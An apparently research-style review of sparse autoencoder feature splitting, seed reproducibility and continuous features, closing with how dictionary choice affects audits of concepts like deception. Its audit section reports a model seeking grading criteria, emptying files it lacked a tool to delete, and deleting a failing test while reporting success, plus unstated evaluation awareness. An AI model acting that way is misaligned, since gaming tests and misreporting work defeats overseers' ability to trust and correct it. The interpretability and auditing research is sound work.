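A critical temperature is a property of the data. If the data equally determined how a dictionary's latents split, two SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights should split in the same places. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the latents of two such TopK SAEs one to one and counted a pair as shared if the encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The SAEs shared 42% of their latents for Pythia-160m, with dictionaries of 32,768 latents, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,072.

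Even with nine SAEs trained from different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these latents were easy to interpret, so a sensible explanation for a latent is not evidence that another run would find it.

Small dictionaries agree much more:

| Dictionary size | Trained on | Latents shared by two seeds | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
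| 15 | sentence activations | 93.3% | *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* |
| 512 | Gemini embeddings | 91.8% | Peng and colleagues |
| 4,096 | Gemini embeddings | 87.0% | Peng and colleagues |
| 32,768 | Gemini embeddings | 54.5% | Peng and colleagues |
| 32,768 | Pythia-160m | 42% | Paulo and Belrose |
| 131,072 | Llama 3 8B | 30% | Paulo and Belrose |

The rows use different models and slightly different matching rules, and the largest of the three Gemini dictionaries also had a higher $k$. But Paulo and Belrose found the same decline when they changed only the dictionary size on Pythia-160m.

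*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found a less regular pattern. It called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other seeds. As the dictionary grew from 16,384 latents to 65,536, the stable share fell in seven of the nine model layers tested and rose in two. At layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, it fell from 68% to 51%. But because the dictionary had quadrupled, the number of stable latents still tripled at that layer and more than doubled at every layer tested. Larger dictionaries therefore contain more reproducible latents and also more that depend on the seed.

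How much runs disagree also depends on the SAE. In GPT-2, 81% of latents were stable in a ReLU SAE with a penalty on activity, compared with 52% in a TopK SAE with a similar L0, though the ReLU SAE explained less of the variance (83% against 89%). *Position* (2025), which argues that researchers should prioritize consistency between runs, reports that well-chosen TopK designs can reach 0.80 on a scale where 1 means the runs found equivalent dictionaries. Most of these studies used the same data order for every seed, which probably makes the runs agree more.

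### Whether early splits are more reproducible than late ones

The higher agreement between small dictionaries suggests that early splits are more reproducible, as does an experiment with SAEs that learn their latents in order of importance. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) compares such SAEs with nested SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, using 4,096 latents. The ordered SAEs agreed more across seeds than the nested ones on the most important latents, but this advantage disappeared somewhere between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 latents.

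Cluster theory offers one possible reason why late splits vary. A cluster splits along its longest axis, but when it is nearly round, many directions become unstable at almost the same temperature, and small accidents determine which one it splits along. Gerasimov and colleagues found something similar in dictionaries. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and looked at the latents that almost never reappeared. Individually, these latents changed with the seed, but together they occupied much the same subspace in every run, as if each run had split the same region along different axes.

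They reproduced the effect with 100 artificial features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time. The features were real and separate, so an unstable latent doesn't prove that there is no distinct feature to find.

Lim and colleagues found that latents with close neighbours tend to recur across seeds. Since splitting produces such neighbours, this is some evidence against late splits being arbitrary. Lim and colleagues also checked that the matches were not just any nearby latent. Matched latents fired on the same tokens, with a typical correlation of 0.90, while the next closest latent in the other run showed almost no correlation.

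These experiments compare whole dictionaries rather than following a single latent as it splits. In those dictionaries, early latents also tend to be common, and common latents receive more training data. The atomic view predicts the same pattern, since common atoms should be the easiest to recover. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to take one broad latent, find what replaces it in several runs, and check whether it splits at the same size and in the same way each time.

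### A test on a fine grid of dictionary sizes

The size comparisons so far are too coarse to show a threshold. Peng and colleagues doubled the dictionary at each step, as Leask and colleagues did with GPT-2. A latent that split abruptly at a dictionary size of 20,000 would look the same as one that changed gradually between 17,000 and 32,000. Researchers also identified the splits after training, when it is easy to find an explanation that fits.

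A better test would predict the splits first. A researcher could train a dictionary of 4,096 latents and choose a few hundred broad ones. For each, they would collect the inputs on which it fires and calculate the largest variance that the active latents fail to reconstruct. They would then publish the expected order of the splits and the axis along which each should occur, before training any larger dictionaries. The competing accounts give different orders:

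| Account | Broad latents that should split first |
|---|---|
| Growth acts as cooling | Those with the largest unexplained variance, however rarely they fire |
| Growth adds codevectors to a clustering | Those where frequency times the error saved is greatest |
| Larger dictionaries recover atoms | Those that blend several atoms, while latents for single atoms persist |
| The objective produces the splits | Those with children that rarely occur apart from them, with the order changing under a different loss |

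The most useful latents would be those on which the accounts differ, such as rare latents with large variance and common ones with small variance.

The cooling account predicts critical temperatures, so testing it on dictionaries requires a curve that relates temperature to dictionary size. The researcher could estimate this curve from half of the latents, then use it to predict the sizes at which the other half should split. If cooling is the right description, the same curve should work for all the latents.

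Raising the dictionary size by 5% at a time from 4,096 to 16,384 would take about 30 dictionaries, or 150 with five seeds per size. This is feasible for a small model, since Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 for a single setting. The researcher should examine each seed separately, because averaging runs that split abruptly at different sizes would produce a smooth curve. A sharp threshold set by the data would appear as a jump within one or two steps, at nearly the same size in every run.

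Repeating the grid with a higher L0 would make the results easier to interpret, since the broad latents that Peng and colleagues lost at intermediate sizes came back when more latents could fire. It would also help to grow some dictionaries by adding latents to a trained one, as Chanin and colleagues did to detect hedging. A narrow latent could then actually develop from a broad one, and a difference between seeds could no longer be mistaken for a split.

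## Whether splitting ever stops

A dictionary size can be canonical only if splitting ends there, or at least pauses. Clustering has a natural stopping point for concepts that come in separate kinds, such as the chemical elements, but not for concepts that vary continuously, such as temperature. A single SAE latent, however, can represent a whole range of strengths, so further splitting of a continuous concept is useful only when the concept varies in direction. How useful it is depends on the training objective.

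### Separate groups and continuous ranges

Suppose the data are spread evenly along a segment of length 1. The best $K$ codevectors divide it into $K$ equal pieces. Points spread evenly over a piece of length $1/K$ have a variance of $1/K^2$ divided by 12, so the average squared error is

$$\frac{1}{12K^2}$$

The error is 0.083 with one codevector, 0.021 with two, 0.009 with three and 0.005 with four. Adding a second codevector removes 75% of the error, adding a third removes 56% of what is left, and adding a fourth removes 44% of what remains after that. The gains shrink smoothly and no number of codevectors stands out, unlike in the four-point example, where two codevectors removed 99% of the error.

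Annealing doesn't pick out a number either. The segment has a variance of 1/12, so the first split comes at $T = 1/6$. If we treat the assignments as hard, each half is a copy of the segment at half the length, with a quarter of the variance, so the next splits come at $T = 1/24$ and $T = 1/96$. Every plateau spans the same factor of four in temperature. These later values are rough because neighbouring pieces touch and their soft assignments overlap, but the data has no gaps that would make a later plateau stand out.

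Rose gives a theorem that the codevectors still occupy separate positions at each temperature unless the data come from a Gaussian or a sum of Gaussians, and that their number is finite if their positions are bounded. Finding a few distinct codevectors is therefore not evidence that the data contain distinct groups.

### Why a Gaussian cluster breaks up all at once

A cluster normally splits along its longest axis, but a round Gaussian cluster has the same variance, $\sigma^2$, in every direction, so every direction becomes unstable at the same temperature, $T = 2\sigma^2$. Rose calls the result an "explosion". In the example with six Gaussian clusters of equal variance, all six reached this temperature together, which explains the jump from six codevectors to nineteen.

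The missing axis is only part of the explanation, because a Gaussian along a line has just one axis and also breaks up this way. Its rate-distortion curve is $R = \tfrac{1}{2}\log(\sigma^2/D)$, which has a slope of $-1/(2D)$. Setting this equal to $-1/T$ gives an error of $D = T/2$. The best codevectors then follow a Gaussian distribution of their own, with variance

$$\sigma^2 - \frac{T}{2}$$

At $T = 2\sigma^2$ this variance is zero and the codevectors coincide. Just below that temperature, their positions follow a narrow, continuous bell curve. If $\sigma^2 = 1$, for example, their variance is 0.05 at $T = 1.9$. The number of distinct positions therefore goes from one to infinity without stopping at any finite number in between. With a finite sample the number stays finite, but it depends on which points happened to be drawn.

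For separate Gaussian groups of equal variance, the explosion is a natural end to splitting, because by then all the groups have separated and only the spread within each group remains.

### One latent for every ray

An SAE can represent the whole segment, like the four points, with two latents pointing in opposite directions from the middle. Dorrell proves that two latents are enough for any data along a single line. One is enough when the penalty is small and more than half of the points sit at the lowest value. In a test, an SAE trained with ten latents available used only two. Dorrell uses this to explain the pairs of opposite latents that other researchers found in SAEs for Gemma 2. Those latents fire on 10% to 50% of inputs.

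Variation in direction, by contrast, can require more latents. As in absorption, a single latent pointing straight from the decoder offset to a vector can reconstruct it with less total activity than two latents with different directions. With unlimited latents, the loss is therefore lowest when every data point has a latent pointing at it. Points on the same ray from the offset can share a latent because they differ only in how strongly it fires, so the number of latents needed is the number of distinct rays.

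The sparsity penalty lowers this number by leaving some points without a latent. For a point at distance $r$ from the offset, the best activation $a$ of an aligned latent minimises $(r-a)^2 + \lambda a$, which gives

$$a = \max\left(r - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\ 0\right)$$

Points within $\lambda/2$ of the offset therefore activate no latents. (Dorrell writes the penalty as $2\lambda$, so this distance is $\lambda$ in that notation.) The offset's position also determines which points share a ray. With a very small penalty, the best offset is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data. When Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on cross-shaped data, the offset settled at the centre and only four latents were active, one for each arm.

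There is also a test for when to stop adding latents. A new latent that fires slightly along a reconstruction error of length $e$ reduces the squared error by about $2e$ per unit of activity and adds $\lambda$ to the penalty, so it helps only if $e$ is greater than $\lambda/2$. Dorrell shows that if a dictionary is at a local minimum of the loss and no data point has an error longer than $\lambda/2$, no larger dictionary can achieve a lower loss.

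A circle never quite passes this test, because each of its points lies on a different ray from the centre. With $n$ evenly spaced latents, two neighbours can reconstruct any point between them exactly. On a circle of radius 1, their total activity averages $\tan(\pi/n)/(\pi/n)$. If every point had its own latent, the average would be 1, the minimum.

| Latents on the circle | Average activity | Excess over the minimum |
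|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.273 | 0.273 |
| 8 | 1.055 | 0.055 |
| 16 | 1.013 | 0.013 |
| 32 | 1.003 | 0.003 |

Each doubling cuts the excess to about a quarter, the same rate at which the squared error falls on the segment. Splitting always lowers the loss, but the reductions soon become very small.

Real dictionaries are far too small to reach the limit of one latent per ray, because researchers train SAEs on billions of activation vectors and hardly any two would lie on exactly the same ray. Dorrell's analysis also leaves out the encoder, which matters for continuous features.

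### Why a fixed limit on active latents leads to the opposite answer

Peng and colleagues conclude that splitting should end once each atom has its own latent. Dorrell's theory disagrees because it defines sparsity differently. Dorrell's loss penalises total activity but does not limit how many latents may fire, whereas Peng and colleagues' only sparsity constraint is a limit on that number.

Suppose two perpendicular atoms vary independently in strength. If two latents can fire at once, one latent per atom reconstructs every combination exactly, so a third can't reduce the error. With a penalty on activity, a third latent is still useful because representing a combination with one latent takes less total activity than using two. When the strengths are 1 and 0.5, for example, the total is 1.12 instead of 1.5. Each ratio of strengths is a different direction, so a separate latent for each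 ratio reduces the penalty. Independent variation in strength therefore creates endless directions for latents to split into in Dorrell's theory, although it helps identify the atoms in the theory of Peng and colleagues.

Requiring dictionaries to be well behaved also rules out one latent per ray. But it wouldn't prevent splitting under an activity penalty, because absorption can occur with only two latents, and their directions form a well-behaved pair.

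The recovery principle doesn't settle what happens on a circle. It assumes that the strengths of atoms active together can vary freely, but on a circle the horizontal strength fixes the size of the vertical one.

### How many latents a continuous feature can take

Continuous features could also slow the discovery of rare ones. In the model by Michaud and colleagues, a dictionary divides its latents between features to minimise the total loss. Suppose the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on a feature with $n$ latents is proportional to $n^{-\beta}$. A high $\alpha$ means feature frequency falls quickly with rank, and a low $\beta$ means extra latents keep reducing the loss on a feature even when it already has many.

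If $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to dictionary size $M$. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as

$$M^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, for example, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary 100 times larger would represent only about 25 times as many features. Most of the new latents would split features that the smaller dictionary already represented into finer pieces.

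To estimate $\beta$, Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial circles and hyperspheres (spheres in more dimensions). On a circle, the loss levelled off after dozens of latents. On higher-dimensional hyperspheres, it kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents, and $\beta$ was about 0.05 for those with six to eight dimensions. This difference makes sense because halving the distance between latents on a $D$-dimensional surface takes about $2^D$ times as many latents.

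All the points in those experiments were at the same distance from the centre. When the distance varied from 0.5 to 2, the loss stopped falling once there were about two latents per dimension, one in each direction along each axis. Both ReLU SAEs and JumpReLU SAEs, which use a learned threshold for firing, showed this. Since real features often vary in intensity, Michaud and colleagues consider this probably the strongest argument that continuous features will not use up large dictionaries.

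Dorrell's argument doesn't predict this result, because changing a point's distance from the origin leaves it on the same ray. The encoder is a likely reason for the difference. A latent fires when the vector's component along its encoder direction exceeds a fixed threshold. If the threshold lets it fire within 22.5° of that direction at distance 0.5, it will fire within about 77° at distance 2, so it can't represent a narrow range of directions at every intensity. A TopK encoder might not have this problem, because it compares latents with one another instead of with a fixed threshold, but Michaud and colleagues did not test one.

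The value of $\alpha$ in real models is also uncertain. Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents in two Gemma Scope dictionaries by how often they fired and found that frequency scaled as rank to the power −0.57 in one and −0.74 in the other. From this they inferred that $\alpha$ is about 0.5 to 0.7. But the power in their formula is $-(1+\alpha)$, so these slopes imply a negative $\alpha$, which would mean that continuous features are not a serious problem. However, the slopes cover only latents ranked from 100 to 10,000, and splitting changes how often latents fire. Another rough estimate of $\alpha$, from how language models improve with size, is 0.07 to 0.34. That is higher than the $\beta$ for the hyperspheres, so it remains unclear whether continuous features are a serious problem.

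They also looked for crowded latents in Gemma Scope, since finely dividing a curve should produce neighbours with almost identical decoder directions. They found few. Some dictionaries had 10 to 100 latents with a cosine above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one they examined closely, every such neighbour was dead. This is evidence against very fine division but not against coarser division, since twelve latents spaced evenly around a circle would have neighbouring cosines of only 0.87.

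### Continuous features in trained models

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for continuous features in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. A manifold here is a curve or surface on which a concept's activations appear to lie. For some concepts, they varied one value in a fixed sentence, such as the temperature in "Today it's {f} degrees Fahrenheit outside", and collected the activation at the last token. Temperatures and ages formed lines, days of the week a circle, and years a helix.

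These shapes also affected the model's output. The team averaged the activations for each of two neighbouring values, such as Wednesday and Thursday, and moved the model's activation gradually from one average to the other. As they did, the probabilities of relevant next words changed smoothly. This is good evidence that the model uses intermediate positions, at least for the handful of concepts the team tested this way.

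They then trained five types of SAE with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. Most of these SAEs had 64, 128 or 256 latents active at a time. An SAE can represent a curve compactly by using the same few latents for all of it, as two perpendicular axes represent every point in a plane. It can also tile the curve, with different latents firing on different parts. Bhalla and colleagues call tiling with almost no overlap "shattering". In dilution, many overlapping latents fire and no small group accounts for the whole curve.

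The trained SAEs mostly showed dilution. For each concept, the team added latents to the reconstruction one at a time, choosing those that explained the most variance. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the curve occupied. When the concept was calendar years, some latents fired on years ending in a particular digit, while others carried information about the decade. Even a smoothly varying concept can therefore have parts that divide naturally into a fixed number of pieces, such as the ten digits.

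The number of latents allowed to fire, $k$, also mattered in a simulation with 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals. TopK SAEs with 512 latents came closest to a compact representation when $k$ was about four. They shattered the shapes when $k$ was smaller and diluted them when it was much larger. This suggests a different $k$ could stop some of the splitting, although none of the settings tested on Llama gave a compact representation.

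Tiling may also explain some of the disagreement between training runs, because two dictionaries can divide the same circle at different points. When Bhalla and colleagues compared SAEs of different types, the decoder directions matched poorly, but the SAEs' activations on inputs from a single manifold matched closely. The experiment compared only two dictionary sizes and averaged the main results over SAE types, so it doesn't show whether larger dictionaries divide the curves more finely.

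Tiling appears in other language models too. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku represents character counts on curved manifolds, which families of sparse latents cut into pieces. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) reports tests on four ordered quantities in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3 4B: bracket depth, indentation, table position and the size of numbers. Tiled curves appeared only when the token itself determined the value. Ordered quantities that required information from several positions or an understanding of meaning had higher-dimensional or less coherent representations.

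Separate latents can also make it hard to tell whether the model's own representation is continuous. In *Features Emerge as Discrete States*, Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a 512-latent SAE on a model that reconstructs three-dimensional shapes. Position in space is continuous, but most latents fired in stripes along one axis. When they gradually removed a latent from the activations, parts of the shape disappeared and reappeared elsewhere instead of sliding. They concluded that the model itself stores position as discrete states.

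The stripes alone don't show that the model stores position in discrete steps, because an SAE would also produce them by tiling a continuous range. The jumps are better evidence, but removing one latent can push the activation off the curve to a point the model doesn't normally produce. A stronger test would move activations gradually between neighbouring positions, as Bhalla and colleagues did. If the shape still jumped, the model would probably be storing position in discrete steps.

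### Concepts with and without a natural stopping point

Splitting could stop naturally for concepts with separate kinds, such as chemical elements or the letters of the alphabet. Once each kind has a latent, further splitting captures only variation within a kind. However, the SAE must allow enough latents to fire, and a penalty on their activity can still favor extra latents for combinations of kinds.

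A quantity that varies only in strength along one direction should need one or two latents, however finely its values vary. Temperature and age might be examples, but only if Llama represents them along lines that are straight enough. Under an activity penalty, even a slight curve creates some incentive to add latents.

A concept that varies continuously in direction, such as hue or the time within a week, has no natural number of pieces. The names of the seven days could have seven latents, but Bhalla and colleagues also varied the time of day, which can fill the gaps between the days. A compact set of axes would avoid choosing a number of pieces, but the SAEs they trained on Llama did not learn such a set. When latents tile the concept instead, the researcher has to decide how much precision is useful.

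A model that represents all these kinds of concept is unlikely to have one dictionary size at which splitting stops everywhere. Some families of latents could stop splitting at a natural size while others continue.

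## What this means for auditing a model's concepts

An auditor of a model's internals wants to know whether the model represents a concept, such as deception, and on which inputs. If the auditor looks for a latent that matches the concept, the result depends partly on the dictionary. A small dictionary may have no such latent. A larger one may have a broad latent that misses some cases because narrower latents fire instead. The concept may also be split among several narrow latents that nobody has recognised as a group. In each case, the concept looks rarer in the model than it is.

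### Counting a concept that has split

Suppose a concept occurs in 1,000 of the inputs an auditor examines. The parent latent fires on 600 of them. Four child latents fire on 120, 90, 60 and 30 of the other 400, without overlap.

| What the auditor reads | Inputs found | Reported share |
|---|---|---|
| The largest child only | 120 | 12% |
| The parent only | 600 | 60% |
| The parent and all four children | 900 | 90% |
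| Labels made without the dictionary | 1,000 | 100% |

None of the five latents fires on the last 100 inputs, so no amount of grouping will reveal them.

The parent's misses follow a pattern, which makes them worse than random ones. If the concept is deception and one child fires on lies about test results, the parent will fail to fire on many of those lies. The auditor may then conclude that the model doesn't represent deception when it misreports its tests. Collecting more inputs won't correct this, because the parent will keep missing the same kind of case.

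Changing the dictionary can also create a false trend. If the parent in a smaller dictionary fired on 850 of the same 1,000 inputs, an auditor who switched to the larger dictionary would see the concept fall from 85% to 60% even though the model had not changed.

To find the children, an auditor could look for decoder directions similar to the parent's, but this can miss latents that have absorbed only a little of the parent's direction, like the latent for "short" in the first-letter experiments. It is safer to take labelled inputs that the parent misses and look for latents that fire on them much more often than on inputs without the concept. The auditor should use half of the labelled data to choose the latents and the other half to measure their coverage, since a few latents in a large dictionary will fit any small sample by chance.

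Reading the whole family also brings more false alarms. Suppose the 1,000 inputs come from a collection of 10 million, and each of the five latents also fires on 0.02% of inputs without the concept, again without overlap. The parent alone flags 600 real cases and about 2,000 false ones, while the family flags 900 real cases and about 10,000 false ones. The share of flags that are correct falls from 23% to 8%. The family is therefore better for estimating how often a concept occurs, if the auditor corrects for the false alarms, but it may be too noisy for choosing which transcripts to read.

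### How often latents miss similar text

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested how reliably latents fire on text similar to what normally activates them. For each latent, they collected 15 short passages on which it fired and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten more like them. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it fires. The prompt did not describe the latent, so a badly worded description could not lower the score.

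To check whether the generated passages were poor imitations, the team mixed 62 passages that had failed to activate a latent with genuine examples and unrelated text, and asked people to rate them without knowing which was which. The raters judged 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the latent's usual text, compared with 83% of the genuine examples.

Sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew. In Gemma Scope dictionaries, average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 with about 65,000 latents and between 0.85 and 0.87 with about a million, so the average latent in the larger dictionaries missed roughly twice as many test passages. At a given size, dictionaries with a higher L0 did better. The team found the same decline in seven types of SAE on two language models, with L0 held near 80. One of the seven, the nested type, greatly reduces absorption, so absorption may not be the whole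 cause.

These averages exclude 51% of the latents sampled at the smaller dictionary size and 79% at the larger. Tian and colleagues dropped any latent with fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens, and any that often stopped firing when they cut its examples down to a short window. The comparison therefore covers fairly common latents that depend on only a few words of context, and we can infer little from it about the rare ones that a large dictionary adds.

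The test probably also underestimates absorption. It starts from passages on which the latent fires, and those passages contain few of the cases where a child latent fires in its place. The new passages are likely to omit those cases too. In the hypothetical, the parent latent could score close to 100% for sensitivity and still fail to fire on 400 of the 1,000 inputs.

Some latents with clear labels had low sensitivity. In a dictionary with a million latents, Tian and colleagues looked at 1,347 whose labels predicted their activity well. Of these, 82 (about 6%) fired on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 (about 2%) fired on no more than a fifth. Most well-labelled latents were fairly reliable, but an auditor could not have picked out the exceptions by reading the labels.

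### Whether a matching latent is good evidence

An auditor who finds a latent for a concept still has to decide how strong that evidence is. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs that were partly random. One version fixed the decoder directions at random values and trained the rest. Another let each decoder direction move, but kept its cosine with its random starting direction at 0.8 or above. A third fixed the encoder's weights instead of the decoder directions. The dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B had 73,728 latents.

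| Test | Partly random SAEs | Ordinary SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| How well a label predicts when the latent fires | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting a known concept from one latent | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The results are less damning than the table suggests, because the version that came closest to the ordinary SAEs on most measures had movable directions and a lot of room to learn. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to the start. When the decoder directions were fixed, the score for changing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62.

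When a single latent was used to predict a concept, even an SAE with fixed random directions reached an accuracy of 0.70 at one setting, the same as the ordinary SAE. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the chance matches that any large dictionary contains. An auditor who searches a whole dictionary for the best match should therefore run the same search on a random dictionary of the same size and report both scores. A latent that detects the concept well on fresh labelled data is useful whatever the random dictionary scores, but its accuracy doesn't show that the model uses that latent's direction as a unit.

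The same team also tested whether an SAE with the right dictionary size recovers every feature. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE 3,200 latents and the correct L0. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four SAE types recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43%. Twenty active features in 100 dimensions is very crowded, and real models have thousands of dimensions, so these rates may be lower than they would be in real models. But the results show that a missing latent doesn't always mean the dictionary was too small. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a case against using them.

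### Text unlike the dictionary's training data

A label that is accurate on one kind of text can be wrong on another. Dorrell tested a dictionary of 24,576 latents, trained on GPT-2 small's activations on English web text, on other material. In an optimal dictionary, no latent should fire only when another one does. The dictionary met this condition for every pair of latents on English Wikipedia, but not on French, German or code.

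In English text, one latent fired on foreign words such as "résumé". On French Wikipedia, it fired so widely that it was active whenever a latent for words like "as" fired, though the two had almost never fired together in English. In Python code, a latent that normally fired on names of islands and beaches fired inside nested indentation. An auditor who relied on that latent's English label would wrongly report that the model was representing islands.

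Dorrell also checked dictionaries of several sizes for patterns that they should have captured but left out. On code, 18 of the 768 latents in the smallest dictionary exceeded the limit, by up to 1.9 times. In the largest, only four did, by 1% to 5%. The largest dictionary therefore did better on this unfamiliar text, but it still failed the check.

These tests need no labels, so Dorrell suggests them as a simple way to detect when a dictionary no longer fits the data. A failure is a good reason to relabel the latents on the new text, but a pass is weaker evidence because the pairwise check is so easy to pass.

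### Audits that used dictionaries

Anthropic has published the most detail about using dictionaries to examine its own models before release. It reports the results in system cards, which describe how it tested each model. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) was Anthropic's first to include mechanistic interpretability tools among its evaluations. For Claude Opus 4.6, in 2026, Anthropic tried using SAE latents, along with two other interpretability methods, to investigate the model's behaviour.

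The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes how Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, but it doesn't give the dictionary's size or compare it with other sizes. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of third-party notes on the card, lists latents with numbers as high as 1,655,515. If the numbering is consecutive, the dictionary had more than 1.6 million latents.

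The auditors first drew up a list of concepts, including deception, distress and awareness of being evaluated. They found latents for these by comparing prompts that contained a concept with similar prompts that did not, and later added others they noticed while reading transcripts. They sampled transcripts from training and recorded each latent's highest activation in each one. They flagged a transcript if that value was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed uninteresting ones, such as those in which the model was only reading about the concept. People reviewed the most worrying groups.

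Reviewing transcripts flagged by a list of latents turned up behaviour that mattered. A latent labelled "strategic manipulation" fired while the model searched the file system for the criteria that would determine its score. In another case, the model lacked a tool for deleting files and emptied them instead, and a latent for guilt and shame fired as it planned this. The method is good at finding examples, but it can't measure how common a behaviour is. If a child latent fires in place of the listed one, reviewers never see the transcript unless another latent on the list flags it.

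One case in the card appears to show the first kind of error, a concept with no latent. The model had instructions to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a different test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. Anthropic examined the episode with the SAE and an activation verbalizer, a version of the model trained to describe activations in words. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned grading on about 10% of the tokens, including worry about a penalty for deleting tests. An SAE latent for knowingly breaking rules also fired, but the auditors found no latent for awareness of a grader. Anthropic suspected a limitation of its SAEs and suggested that "they may simply not be large enough".

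That explanation is plausible, but there are others. If the frequency threshold from the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries applies here, and all 1.6 million latents were live, a concept that occurs about once in 1.6 million tokens would have a 50% chance of getting its own latent. Awareness of graders was probably more common than that if the SAE's training data contained many transcripts from training tasks. The concept may instead have been spread over other latents, including the one for breaking rules. The verbalizer could also have been wrong. Anthropic warns that it can produce false details, and the task's instructions mentioned a reward. Training dictionaries of several sizes on the same layer would help distinguish these explanations, and so would training a probe on labelled examples of grader awareness.

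Another problem is that the audit used an SAE trained on one snapshot of the model to analyze several early versions. The auditors therefore probably applied some labels to activations unlike those in the SAE's training data.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require choosing a dictionary size. It trains one copy of a model, the verbalizer, to describe an activation in words, and another to rebuild the activation from that description. The researchers report that in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so, and that they confirmed the findings with independent methods. A written description can name a concept at any level of detail. But concepts are harder to count from descriptions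 than from latents, because the same concept may be worded differently each time, and a fluent description can still be false.

Anthropic continues to examine its models' internals. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, covers this work in its discussion of how reliable the alignment assessment is. This suggests that the company uses the work partly to check what it learns from the models' behaviour.

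### When the concept is known in advance

If the auditor already knows which concept to look for, a supervised probe trained on labelled inputs is usually a better detector than an SAE latent. A probe has no dictionary size to choose, and its training has no sparsity penalty that rewards turning the detector off when a narrower concept is present. In the first-letter experiments, no SAE latent performed as well as the probes.

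Recent work with neurons also supports using labels. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used a model's own neurons as detectors, which need no dictionary because the model's design fixes their number. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

However, a probe's accuracy depends on the examples used to build it. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic built a probe for evaluation awareness from artificial pairs of prompts that described the same situation, with only one prompt in each pair openly calling it a test. The probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. It may have learned to detect explicit talk of testing rather than a model's unstated suspicion that a scenario is artificial. Errors in the verbalizer may also explain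 the weak agreement, since there was no reliable answer to check either method against.

The best reason for an auditor to keep using dictionaries is that probes can't find a concept nobody thought to label. While reading transcripts, Anthropic's auditors added latents that were not on their original list. Neurons may help too, since Shone and Dunlap found that they helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training. An auditor can use latents or neurons to suggest a concept, then label examples and train a probe to measure how often the concept occurs.

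### What the four views advise

An auditor who accepts the cluster view should examine each family of latents over a range of dictionary sizes. Families split at different sizes, so the best size for studying deception may be wrong for studying medical advice. If a family keeps the same members over a wide range of sizes, that is some reason to report the concept at that level of detail. When a parent latent disappears, the auditor should expect its children to together cover most of its cases.

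The atomic view supports using larger dictionaries. Peng and colleagues see promise in scaling SAEs because they expect a large enough dictionary to recover both parents and children. They would also let more latents fire. The fall in average sensitivity at a million latents may not count against this, because the average is taken over a different set of latents at each size. The broad latents could have stayed reliable while newer, narrower ones lowered the average. Following the same parents from one size to the next would show whether they stayed reliable.

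If the training objective causes the splits, adding more latents is not enough. The auditor should use an objective that protects broad latents, such as nested training, and attribute any remaining gaps to the dictionary until other evidence points to the model. Nested dictionaries also lost sensitivity as they grew, so they need the same checks as ordinary ones.

An auditor who chooses dictionary size by purpose would test several dictionaries on the audit task and keep the one that does best. Stitching can then show what a small dictionary lacks. An auditor screening millions of transcripts might accept some missed cases to get fewer false alarms, while one investigating a single incident would want as few misses as possible.

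Despite these differences, the same basic procedure makes sense under all four views:

1. Collect labelled inputs without using the dictionary to choose them. Include every language and format that the audit covers.
2. Search dictionaries of several sizes, and group the latents that cover the concept in each.
3. Report how many labelled cases the best single latent finds and how many the whole family finds, together with their false alarms on ordinary text.
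4. If no latent turns up, state which dictionaries were searched, and test for the concept in another way.

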